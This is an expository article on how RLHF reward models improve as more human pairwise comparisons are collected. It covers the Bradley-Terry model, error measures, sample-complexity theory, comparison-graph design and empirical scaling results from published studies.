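# How reward models improve with more human comparisons, and what choosing the comparisons well can change

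## What is a reward model learned from, and what counts as its error?

A reward model is a statistical model that gives each answer from an AI system a numerical score. Developers fit it to human judgements of which of two answers to the same prompt is better, then train the AI system to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People judge a limited number of pairs, and the model's scores are used in place of human judgement on the far larger number of answers that nobody has looked at. Human judgement is expensive, so it matters how quickly the scores improve with more judgements, and whether choosing the pairs better would speed this up.

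### From two answers to a score

Liu, Shi and Sun's (2026) survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the procedure into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on answers that people have written. In the second stage, the model produces several answers to a prompt, an annotator picks the better of two, and developers fit a reward model to many such choices. In the last stage, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning) so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned starting point. The penalty is there because the score is imperfect, and far from the starting point a high score may no longer indicate a good answer.

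This pipeline uses comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. In an example the survey takes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models, a user asks who the South African president is. One answer gives Jacob Zuma; the other gives Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator prefers the second. That judgement is a comparison, also called a label, and the pair shown to the annotator is a query. The label is only one bit, so it does not record whether the annotator cared about the correct name, the caution or the length.

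Turning such bits into scores takes an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x, y) is the reward of answer y to prompt x, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The curve σ is the logistic curve, and any curve used to turn a reward difference into a probability is called a link function. A reward difference of 0 gives a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 4.6 gives 99%. Because the formula uses only differences, adding the same constant to every reward changes no probability, so no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level of the reward.

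Fitting means choosing the reward function with the lowest logistic loss, which is the average over all labels of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). In practice, developers take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. The rest of the network turns a prompt x and an answer y into a list of features φ(x, y), which is 4,096 numbers long for LLaMA 7B, and the new layer computes a weighted sum η·φ(x, y). Liu and colleagues point out that when the features are held fixed, the fit is an ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore traces modern reward modelling to a 1973 regression version of Bradley-Terry rather than to the original method, which estimated a separate score for each item. The regression version can score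 an answer that has never been compared with another.

A fit small enough to do by hand shows this. Suppose the only feature is the number of relevant facts in an answer, so that the reward is η times that number. Ten people compare two answers that differ by one fact, and seven choose the fuller one. Ten more compare two answers that differ by two facts, and eight choose the fuller one. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

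σ(η) + 2σ(2η) = 2.3,

and a few trial values lead to η ≈ 0.73. The fitted model predicts 68% and 81% where the people gave 70% and 80%; one parameter cannot match both. The average loss falls from 0.693, the value for coin-flipping, to 0.557. For a gap of three facts, which nobody judged, the model predicts 90%.

### Four measures of error

Whether 0.73 is a good estimate depends on what one wants it for, and researchers use four different measures.

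The most direct measure of error is the distance between the learned reward and the true one. Since comparisons determine only differences in reward, the distance has to be measured on those differences. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, weight the error in the parameters by the data. The square of their distance equals the average squared error in the predicted reward difference over the pairs people compared. Parameter errors in directions where the compared answers never differed don't add to this distance.

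Excess loss is the expected logistic loss on new pairs minus the expected loss of the true choice probabilities. It is the part of the loss that training can remove, and it reaches zero only when the predicted probabilities are right.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as a reference judgement. Most benchmarks report it because it requires only labels, not a true reward. It does not measure the size of the gap between two scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that this is acceptable because a reward model only needs to preserve the correct ranking, and any increasing transformation of the true reward does that.

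The fourth measure is the true reward of the answers finally selected. Zhu and colleagues express it as a shortfall, subtracting the true reward of the answer with the highest learned score from that of the best available answer. Nobody can observe the true reward of a human population, so experimenters usually substitute a gold reward model, a fixed and usually larger model that labels the pairs and later grades the selected answers. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts, and fits reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to those labels. This set-up omits the quirks of real annotators, but it lets experimenters measure error against a known reward.

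A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If a reward model scores 99 of 100 answers to a prompt perfectly but puts the worst answer on top, it gets only 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs wrong, so its pairwise accuracy is 98%. But picking its highest-scoring answer gives the worst one. A model whose scores are the true rewards divided by ten has perfect accuracy and ranks the best answer first. But for a pair with a margin (absolute difference in true reward) of 2, it predicts a 55% chance that the better answer is preferred, when the true chance is 88%. Its excess loss on that pair is 0.26, not far below the 0.33 from predicting 50%.

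Zhu and colleagues prove that accurate estimation doesn't guarantee good selection, however much data is collected. In the cases they construct, the fitted parameters converge in the data-weighted distance, but the highest-scoring answers remain, on average, at least 0.1 short of the best for any number of comparisons above one. This happens because errors on answers that the data hardly cover barely affect the distance, yet a single such answer can be selected if it scores high by chance. Lowering the scores of poorly covered answers fixes the problem under the same assumptions.

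Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training a policy is slow whenever the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to produce, however accurately it ranks them. In their experiment, they shrank the gaps between a gold reward's scores but kept their order, so its accuracy stayed at 100%. Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, gained true reward more slowly with this reward than with learned reward models whose accuracy on its own answers was between 59% and 66%. The less accurate models have this advantage only early in training; with long enough training, the true reward they produce levels off sooner and may fall. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N selection, where the system produces N answers and returns the one with the highest score.

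Larger comparisons of reward models fit this division. *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduced a benchmark that counts a reward model as correct when it scores the best of four answers highest. Accuracy on this benchmark strongly predicted best-of-N performance, but in RLHF training it also mattered whether the policy and reward model came from the same base model. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), Shang, Strauss and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even for refined versions of accuracy that did not penalize errors unlikely to do harm. *R-Align* (2026) reports a similarly weak correlation of 0.366 for accuracy on the HelpSteer3 dataset, but its reward models all scored between 73% and 76%, and so narrow a range makes a weak correlation likely.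 This does not explain the result from Shang and colleagues, who chose their 13 models to span a wide range of benchmark scores.

An accuracy figure also depends on which pairs it comes from. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model entirely on pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. It ranked 76% of such pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs produced by the policy. A model trained entirely on the policy's own answers ranked 63% of the UltraFeedback pairs and 66% of the policy's pairs correctly. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) finds that accurate reward models also tend to be well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they assign match observed frequencies. The relationship is imperfect, so a model can do well on one measure and not the other.

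### The floor that label noise sets

Even the true reward function would predict some labels incorrectly. If 70% of people prefer the first of two answers, the best possible predictor gets about 70% of the labels right and has an average loss of 0.611. More comparisons can bring a reward model's loss closer to that minimum but cannot lower the minimum itself.

Noisy labels can set a high floor on a reward model's measured error. When Aouad and colleagues drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model, instead of always labelling the response with the higher gold reward as better, 33.6% of 300,000 labels contradicted the gold order, so even the gold model would match only about 66% of them. A model tested against the gold order itself could still reach 100%. Human labels show comparable disagreement. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on curating preference data, annotators working without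 language models re-labelled pairs that people had already judged. They matched the original label on 81% of the pairs classed as objective and 76% of those classed as subjective. A reward model with an accuracy in the high seventies on human labels may therefore be mediocre if the data are clean, or excellent if the data are contested.

### How much one comparison is worth

Near-ties, pairs with a small margin, produce the noisiest labels, and one might conclude that they waste an annotator's time. The mathematics points largely the other way. Fisher information measures how much a comparison should narrow the estimate of the reward parameters. For a query with feature difference Δφ and choice probability p, under the Bradley-Terry model, it is

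I = p(1 − p) · Δφ Δφᵀ.

The information a comparison gives about the reward model's parameters is the product of two factors. The first is the variance of the label, which is small when one response is almost certain to be preferred. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares such a query to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, from which nobody learns much about either player. The second factor is the outer product of the feature difference with itself, a matrix that records which combinations of parameters the pair gives information about. Information adds up over comparisons, and the paper explains that the inverse of the total approximates the covariance of the estimated parameters once there are many labels.

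p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a pair that splits people 50/50 and 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth as much, for a pair that splits them 99/1. With a single feature and a feature difference of 1, a hundred labels on 50/50 pairs give a standard error of 0.2. Reaching the same precision with 99/1 pairs takes about 2,500 labels.

That ratio assumes equal feature differences, but they are often unequal. In the example with facts, a label on the one-fact pair provides 0.22 units of information, while a label on the two-fact pair provides 0.15 × 2², or 0.61, although its outcome is easier to predict. Two answers with identical features split people evenly, and a label on them provides no information about η. The twenty labels together provide 8.3 units, so the standard error is 1/√8.3 ≈ 0.35, nearly half the estimate of 0.73.

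### Exponent and constant factor

Four times as many labels in the same proportions would halve that standard error to 0.17. This is an example of the pattern error = C·n^(−b), where n is the number of comparisons, b is the exponent (here one half) and C is the constant factor. A scaling law is a formula of this kind, usually fitted to measurements, that relates error to a resource such as data or model size. Taking logarithms gives log(error) = log C − b·log n, so on logarithmic axes the law is a straight line with slope −b and a height that depends on C.

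The table gives the labels needed to reach a target error under three such laws.

| Target error | C = 1, b = ½ | C = ½, b = ½ | C = 1, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 25 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 1,000 |

Halving the constant factor saves three quarters of the labels at every target, while doubling the exponent saves 90% at the loosest target and 99.9% at the strictest. A method that improves only the constant can still save a lot of money, but the fraction of labels it saves does not grow with the size of the project.

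When the error is a loss, one has to subtract its floor before fitting a line, or the curve flattens and the slope is meaningless. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, offers one explanation of where exponents come from. Suppose a task has many components of decreasing importance, n samples suffice to learn the first n^γ of them, and the error left after learning m components shrinks as m^(−r). Then the loss above the floor falls as n^(−rγ). Here r describes the data and γ the efficiency of the learning algorithm, so a measured exponent combines the two. The book presents this as a mechanism, not a theorem about language models, and warns that a fitted line can hold over several orders of magnitude and then fail when a new bottleneck appears.

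### Three unknowns

The calculations so far assumed the Bradley-Terry model and took the pairs as given. In practice, a developer does not initially know the reward function, how people arrive at their answers, or which pairs would be most useful to ask about.

The second of these is the feedback distribution, the probabilities with which people give each possible answer to each query, including their noise and disagreements. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the reward fully determines this distribution, which is convenient but may be false. Liu and colleagues describe a common relaxation, in which an annotator chooses the first response with probability σ(β(r₁ − r₂)), and choices follow the reward more closely when β is larger. Doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so we can't tell from the labels alone whether an annotator is careful with mild preferences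 or careless with strong ones. β may also vary with the prompt, since the same person can be reliable on some kinds and unreliable on others.

Passive querying fixes the pairs to be compared in advance or draws them at random, while adaptive querying chooses each pair or batch based on the answers so far. In the loop that Shen and colleagues describe, developers fit a reward model to a small labelled set, use it to rate a pool of unlabelled pairs by how informative they should be, send the best batch to annotators, refit and repeat. Adaptive querying is appealing because the Fisher information from a pair depends on p, and p depends on the reward that the comparisons are meant to reveal, so nobody can compute the pair's value before collecting some labels. An adaptive method uses its current estimate of p. That estimate may be poor early on, and if people do not choose as the Bradley-Terry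 model assumes, p(1 − p) may misstate the value of a pair however many labels have been collected.

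## How fast should error fall with randomly chosen comparisons, according to theory?

Statisticians have an almost complete answer for one case, where people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, nobody uses earlier answers to pick pairs, and the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features. The typical error is then proportional to √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The known guarantees are much weaker for deep networks that learn their own features.

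### Where √(d/n) comes from

For each compared pair, x is the feature difference Δφ, p is the true probability that people choose the first answer, and y is the label, which is 1 if they chose the first answer and 0 otherwise. The error e is the difference between the fitted and the true weights. Its size ‖e‖ is the data-weighted distance from the previous section, the square root of the average of (e·x)² over the compared pairs. This is the typical error in a predicted reward difference.

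At the true weights, the slope g of the average loss is the average of (p − y)x. Each term has mean zero because y equals 1 with probability p, so the slope is only noise, and averaging n independent terms shrinks it as 1/√n. Its squared size, in units that match the data, is ‖g‖² = gᵀΣ⁻¹g, where Σ is the average of xxᵀ. Each of the d directions adds at most 1/(4n) to the expected value of ‖g‖², because the variance of a label, p(1 − p), is at most ¼. The total is at most d/(4n), so the typical size of the slope, ‖g‖, is at most ½√(d/n).

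The loss also curves upward around the true weights. If γ is the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take, curvature adds at least γ‖e‖²/2 to the loss at the fitted weights. Those weights have the lowest loss of all, so the slope must offset this amount:

γ‖e‖²/2 ≤ ‖g‖·‖e‖, and hence ‖e‖ ≤ 2‖g‖/γ, or about √(d/n)/γ.

Doubling the number of features therefore doubles the labels needed for the same error. With the d = 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B and n = 100,000 labels, √(d/n) is 0.20.

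The argument still holds when the same answer appears in many pairs, because the labels are still independent once the pairs are fixed. Reuse matters more for some other estimators. Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons*, study one that averages the labelled feature differences and does not need the link function. They prove that on the order of dN·log³N/ε² comparisons, about N times the d/ε² above, are enough to reach an error ε with N reused items, but they do not prove that this many are necessary.

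### Reward range and kinds of label

Zhu and colleagues prove a version that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

‖e‖ ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n)),

where C is a universal constant. This form applies when the compared pairs cover every direction in which the weights can vary; otherwise the bound gains a small regularization term. High confidence is cheap, since going from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.001 only raises the logarithm from 3.0 to 6.9.

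The reward range matters far more. γ is p(1 − p) at the largest possible reward difference R, so it is 0.105 for R = 2 and 0.018 for R = 4. (The lemma uses the largest reward in the formula for γ, but the proof requires the largest difference, which can be twice that.) The number of labels the bound requires scales as 1/γ², so doubling the range from 2 to 4 multiplies it by 35. The bound is too pessimistic for large samples, where the inverse of the Fisher information gives an expected ‖e‖² between 4d/n and d/(γn). The same change of range multiplies that upper limit by 6.

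In general, no other way of fitting the same labels can improve the exponent. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that when each item has its own score, every estimator's worst-case squared error is at least of order d/n in the data-weighted distance. Zhu and colleagues note that a similar argument covers general features.

Shah and colleagues find that error depends on d and n in the same way, apart from constant factors, when people give numerical ratings with Gaussian noise instead of comparisons, so the slow improvement isn't explained by a comparison label being a single bit. The choice between ratings and comparisons depends on how noisy a single judgement of each kind is. Asking for the best of m items instead of two also changes only the constant, provided m stays small.

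If ratings are available, a developer can fit either the ratings themselves or the differences between them. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for squared loss. It allows each prompt to shift all of its ratings by an arbitrary amount, as when a rater is harsh on one topic. Differences cancel the shift, so the error bound for fitting differences lacks the floor that the shift causes in the bound for fitting ratings. But when the reward is linear and the shifts are small, fitting differences can be worse, because differencing may raise the variance. The theorems assume observed numerical rewards, so they do not give a rate for learning from human choices.

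### When the estimate is good and the selection is bad

Zhu and colleagues need both a small data-weighted error and a coverage coefficient Λ to bound the true reward of selected answers. Λ is large when the best answers have features that the comparisons hardly tested. Their pessimistic method scores each policy at the lowest value consistent with the data, and its shortfall is at most of order Λ√(d/n), times a further factor of 1/γ. They also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below order Λ√(d/n) across all problems with the same Λ. Doubling Λ therefore quadruples the number of labels needed to guarantee the same shortfall.

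The failure of the plain estimate described in the previous section arises in an example with four answers and true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Answer | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

All but one of the n comparisons are between A and B. The last is between B and C, and B has a 27% chance of winning it despite being the worse answer. If B wins, the fit gives the first feature a positive weight, and A or B usually gets the highest score, even though its true reward is about 1 below the best answer's. The chance of this does not fall as n grows, so the shortfall persists.

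The pessimistic method measures uncertainty relative to a reference answer, here C. A and B differ from C in the first feature, on which there is only one label, so the method lowers their scores a lot at any n. D differs from C only in the second feature. Nobody compared D with another answer, but A and B differ only in that feature, so the n − 1 labels comparing them help estimate D's score relative to C. D's penalty therefore shrinks as 1/√n, and for large n the method selects C or D.

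The example depends on keeping a single label on the pair B and C at every n. If even 1% of the labels went to that pair, the weight on the first feature would converge too, and the plain estimate would eventually select D. The failure therefore applies to datasets that grow without covering the neglected feature any better, which can happen when developers keep collecting the same kind of pair. Zhu and colleagues consider the RLHF penalty on moving far from the starting policy a practical stand-in for pessimism. The lower bound also relies on a special case, in which the gap between the two leading answers shrinks as 1/√n, so the shortfall can fall faster on a fixed problem.

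### The shape of the comparison graph

Coverage is easiest to see when items share no features and each of d items has its own score. The comparisons then form a graph in which the items are points and two points are joined if somebody compares them. If the graph has separate pieces, no number of labels on those pairs can place one piece above or below another. If it is connected, Shah and colleagues show that the data-weighted squared error is of order d/n whatever the graph's shape. The total squared error in the scores themselves is at most of order d/(λ₂n), where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, the matrix Σ from the derivation. λ₂ is small when the graph has a bottleneck.

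The table gives their results for four graphs, with labels spread evenly over the joined pairs. The last column is a large-sample calculation for 100 equally good items, so every label is a coin flip.

| Pairs compared | Order of total squared error | Labels needed, relative to comparing all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | d²/n | 1 |
| One item with each of the others | d²/n | 2 |
| All pairs within two halves, plus one link | between d³/n and d⁴/n | 14 |
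| Each item with the next in a row | between d³/n and d⁴/n | 34 |

Comparing neighbours in a row does badly because the score difference between the two ends is a sum of 99 estimated steps, and their errors accumulate. Other sparse graphs can still reach d²/n. Comparing one item with each of the others does so with only 99 distinct pairs, as do expander graphs, where each item has only a few partners but no group is nearly cut off.

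In every case in the table, the squared error falls as 1/n, so a fixed choice of pairs changes the constant factor but not the exponent. The constant can still be large. For items in a row, the penalty in the last column is (d + 1)/3, which grows with the number of items. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) points out that connectivity is enough for exact recovery from unlimited labels only in models like Bradley-Terry.

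RLHF compares answers to the same prompt, so giving every answer a separate score would split the comparison graph into at least one disconnected piece per prompt. Features shared across prompts connect them. The feature differences between compared answers must then cover every relevant direction, with more than a handful of pairs for each.

### One parameter error, several exponents

Suppose the fitted reward differences are off by a typical amount ε, which falls as n^(−½). How fast the other measures of error fall depends on how each varies with ε.

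An error of size ε can reverse the order of a pair only if the margin is about ε or smaller. In most collections of pairs, margins range continuously down to zero, and the share of pairs with a margin below t is roughly proportional to t when t is small. The misordered share therefore falls in proportion to ε, which shrinks as n^(−½). If every margin exceeded some minimum, the misordered share would drop roughly exponentially in n once ε was well below that minimum.

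Excess loss falls as ε², where ε is the error in the predicted reward difference between two responses. Zhu and colleagues write the expected loss as the randomness of the labels plus a divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, and this divergence is the excess loss. It has its minimum, zero, at the true probabilities, so it has no linear term there. To leading order it is ½·p(1 − p)ε², where p is the true probability that the first response is preferred. For a maximum-likelihood fit of d parameters to n comparisons, the average excess loss is d/(2n) to leading order, which does not depend on the range of the rewards.

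The gap between accuracy on new human labels and its ceiling also shrinks as ε². People choose the better answer in a pair with a small margin m with probability about ½ + m/4, so reversing the pair lowers expected accuracy on it by only about m/2. The share of pairs reversed is proportional to ε, and so is the loss on each, which makes the total loss proportional to ε².

In an example with d = 100 features, whose differences are independent standard normal variables, and true weights of length 1, the better answer wins 67.5% of comparisons. This is close to the two-thirds in the simulated labels of Aouad and colleagues. For a large number of comparisons n, the expected squared error in a reward difference is about 486/n. The share of pairs that the fitted weights misorder is the angle between the fitted and true weights divided by π.

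| Comparisons n | Typical error in a reward difference | Misordered pairs | Shortfall in accuracy on human labels | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.44 | 13.1% | 1.6 points | 0.0200 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 6.9% | 0.5 points | 0.0050 |
| 40,000 | 0.11 | 3.5% | 0.1 points | 0.0013 |

Each fourfold increase in labels halves the values in the second and third columns and divides those in the last two by about four. Testing the same models would give an exponent of ½ against a gold reward model's ordering and 1 by excess loss, so published exponents are comparable only if they describe the same measure.

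In the table, sixteen times as many comparisons remove nearly three quarters of the ordering mistakes but raise accuracy on held-out human labels by only 1.5 points. With 2,000 test pairs, the standard error of a measured accuracy is about 1 point, so a developer could easily conclude that the extra comparisons hadn't helped.

### Approximation error and the size of the model

So far we have assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of the given features. If it isn't, more labels only bring the fit closer to the best approximation those features allow. A larger or more flexible model can reduce the remaining error, called approximation error, but it usually increases estimation error, which comes from having finitely many labels. In the worked example, going from 100 to 200 features at n = 10,000 raises the estimation part of the excess loss from 0.005 to 0.010. The new features therefore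 lower the total excess loss only if they cut the approximation part by more than 0.005.

Neural networks complicate this because their features change during training. When Zhu and colleagues extend their analysis to smooth nonlinear rewards, the error bound contains a term that does not shrink as n grows, and they leave open how to remove it. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, obtain a bound that does go to zero. They describe each prompt by m numbers between 0 and 1, allow a fixed set of answers, and assume the reward has smoothness s, roughly the number of bounded derivatives it has. They also assume that the graph linking compared answers is well connected and that training finds the best fit.

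For a network of fixed width and depth D, Luo and colleagues bound the approximation error at order D^(−2s/m) and the estimation error at order D/√n, ignoring logarithms. A deeper network therefore lowers the first bound but raises the second. The two balance when D grows as n^(m/(2m+4s)), and the squared reward error is then at most of order n^(−s/(m+2s)). When m is much larger than s, this depth grows roughly as √n, so by this analysis four times as many comparisons justify a network about twice as deep. Luo and colleagues prefer adding depth to adding width because the number of parameters grows linearly with depth but quadratically with width.

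The resulting rates are very slow. With m = 10 and s = 2, the exponent is 1/7, so halving the bound on squared error takes 128 times as many labels, compared with twice as many in the linear case. With m = 100, the exponent is 1/52, and halving the bound takes about 4.5 quadrillion times as many labels. The theorem assumes only that the reward is smooth in all m inputs, and rewards for real text presumably have more structure. The bound is also loose in places. Even if the network can represent the true reward exactly, the estimation part of the bound on excess loss falls only as about n^(−½), while the linear theory gives n^(−1). These rates guarantee only that error falls at least this fast, so a developer may see it fall faster.

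A simulation by Luo and colleagues supports the trade-off itself. They fitted networks to 16,384 simulated comparisons, with ten-dimensional prompts and two possible answers. The networks ranged in width from 4 to 4,096 and in depth from 3 to 13. As they grew, the shortfall in true reward first fell and then rose again, and a broad range of sizes came close to the best result. All the networks were trained from scratch, whereas a reward model starts from a pretrained language model, so the simulation is weak evidence of the size beyond which a real reward model would get worse.

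### What clear preferences add

Luo and colleagues also use a margin condition, which limits how often the best answer nearly ties with a rival. They assume that the share of prompts on which people choose the best answer over a given rival with a probability within t of one half is at most proportional to t^κ, so a larger κ means fewer near-ties. (Their parameter α equals κ/(1 + κ).) If the squared reward error is E, the shortfall of the selected answers is then at most of order E^((1+κ)/(3+κ)). The exponent is 1/3 without a margin condition and approaches 1 as near-ties disappear.

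Part of this gain comes from comparing against a weak bound. When the wrong answer is selected, the shortfall is at most the sum of the scoring errors on the two answers involved, so the average shortfall is at most of order √E even without a margin condition. The margin condition improves on this bound only when κ exceeds 1. A positive density of near-ties, as in the worked example, corresponds to κ = 1, where the two bounds have the same exponent.

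Luo and colleagues' theorem shows that a given reward error does less harm when few prompts have a near-tie for the best response. They take this as support for filtering out ambiguous pairs. But deleting near-tied pairs from the training data does not change which prompts the system will face, and it discards labels that often carry much Fisher information. In their experiment, they replaced the choice probabilities of some pairs with random values between 0.4 and 0.6, and the shortfall grew with the share of pairs affected. Unlike labels on a genuine near-tie, though, these labels no longer reflected the true reward.

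### A joint law for model size and comparisons

For a reward model with N parameters and n comparisons, a natural formula for the loss is

L(N, n) = L∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·n^(−β).

L∞, the floor set by label noise, has the firmest support, because it follows directly from the decomposition by Zhu and colleagues.

The term A·N^(−α) matches the approximation bound of Luo and colleagues. At fixed width, the number of parameters is proportional to the depth, so the bound gives α = 2s/m, again ignoring logarithms. The bound applies to smooth rewards and networks built to approximate them. It does not account for pretraining, which may be the main reason larger reward models do better.

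For the term B·n^(−β), linear theory gives β = 1 and B = d/2, while the bound for a deep network of fixed size gives β = ½. In both cases B grows with the size of the fitted model, whereas the formula holds it constant. With a constant B, a larger model is always better, but if B grows with N, each number of comparisons has a best model size, beyond which the loss rises. A constant B would be reasonable if larger pretrained models had better features without needing more labels to learn how to weight them. None of these theorems establishes that, so whether B grows with N in real reward models has to be measured.

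## What has been measured as comparisons and model size grow?

In the first studies on language models, doubling the number of human comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out human labels by one to two percentage points. Larger recent experiments still show steady gains on checkable errors, such as a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, but little or no gain on matters of taste.

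### The first measurements

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained reward models on people's choices between two summaries of the same Reddit post. Their dataset has 64,832 comparisons, and their main models had 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite Stiennon and colleagues' estimate that each doubling of the data added 1.1 points of validation accuracy, up to about 65,000 comparisons.

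A year later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters to answer questions using a web browser. People compared pairs of answers, giving about 16,000 comparisons for training and 5,500 for evaluation. Doubling the comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 points, while doubling the parameters raised it by about 0.4, though that trend was noisier. At those rates, doubling the comparisons helps as much as making the model about 23 times larger.

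Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fitted a formula. Crowdworkers talked to an AI assistant and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn, which produced about 96,000 comparisons. The team trained seven sizes of reward model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found roughly

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007·log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015·log(D/(8·10⁴)),

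where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons.

The paper's text does not give the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, doubling D adds 1.0 point and doubling P adds 0.5, close to the estimates of 1.1 for summaries and 0.4 for WebGPT. Base 10 would give less than half as much, so the natural logarithm is more likely. With the natural logarithm, going from 80,000 to 8 million comparisons would raise the accuracy of a 100-billion-parameter model from 72% to 79%, rather than to 75% with base 10.

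The slope is approximate. Bai and colleagues went through the data once at a fixed learning rate and read accuracy off the learning curve, instead of training a separate model for each dataset size. A model trained to completion on 10,000 comparisons might do better than one measured at that point in a longer run, in which case the true curve is flatter.

The formula also did not hold for other data. Accuracy rose less regularly when the team mixed the helpfulness comparisons with others in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke harmful responses. On the summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues, the learning curves changed sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and the team found no simple formula. The team suggests this may be because a model with 6 billion parameters wrote the summaries. The coefficients 0.007 and 0.015 therefore describe one dataset,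 and a developer with different data would have to measure them again.

These studies offer some evidence on whether larger models need more labels. In the formula, the effects of P and D add, so doubling the data raises accuracy by the same amount at any model size. If estimation error grew with model size, larger models should gain more from extra labels. Shen, Sharma and Qin found the opposite on four public datasets, where models with 7 billion parameters gained less from each doubling than models with 350 million or 1 billion. Pretraining probably explains this, since a larger pretrained model starts with better features and has less to learn from the comparisons.

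Larger models also learned better from conflicting data. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mostly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa. When they gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times the usual weight, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% for the smallest model but only 1.5% for the largest.

### Why the straight line has to bend

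Accuracy cannot rise in proportion to the logarithm of the data forever. The formula passes 100% at about 10 trillion comparisons, and disagreement between annotators must stop it well before then. A more plausible curve is a power law with a ceiling:

a(n) = a∞ − C·n^(−b),

where a(n) is the accuracy after n comparisons and a∞ is the ceiling. Its slope against the natural logarithm of n is b·(a∞ − a). This slope shrinks as accuracy approaches the ceiling, but if b is small it changes so slowly that a short stretch looks straight.

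Each row of the table matches the Bai formula at 80,000 comparisons, in both accuracy and slope, for a model with 100 billion parameters.

| Ceiling | Exponent b | 8,000 comparisons | 80,000 | 8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (straight line) | – | 68.5% | 72% | 78.9% |
| 87% | 0.1 | 68.1% | 72% | 77.5% |
| 77% | 0.3 | 67.0% | 72% | 75.7% |
| 73.5% | 1 | 58.5% | 72% | 73.5% |

Between 8,000 and 80,000 comparisons, the first two rows differ by at most 0.4 points. Bai and colleagues held out 5% of their data for testing, or about 4,800 helpfulness comparisons, which gives a standard error of about 0.7 points, larger than that difference. A measured curve could therefore look straight and still have a ceiling of 87%. With a ceiling of 77%, a hundredfold increase in data would add less than 4 points instead of 7.

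The last row uses the exponent that linear theory predicts for accuracy on human labels when the features are fixed. At 8,000 comparisons, its value is 10 points below the straight line, a gap that the measurements would have shown. The measured improvement is much more gradual, which suggests that the models keep learning new and rarer features of good answers rather than only adjusting the weights on a fixed set.

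A good fit also doesn't show which curve is right. In their gold-model experiment, Aouad and colleagues measured the reward of selected answers and varied the number of comparisons by a factor of 500. For their smallest model with noiseless labels, a curve in log n explained 99.0% of the variation and one in √(log n) explained 99.2%. None of the four curves they tried had an upper limit.

### What annotator agreement says about the ceiling

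The ceiling is the accuracy of a predictor that always picks the more popular answer, and it is usually higher than the rate at which two annotators agree. If 80% of people prefer the first of two answers, a model that picks it matches a random person's choice 80% of the time, but two random people agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), because either may be in the minority.

Pairs differ in how contested they are, so an average agreement rate A gives a range for the ceiling and not a single value. If annotators come from the same population and judge independently, then

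A ≤ ceiling ≤ ½ + ½√(2A − 1).

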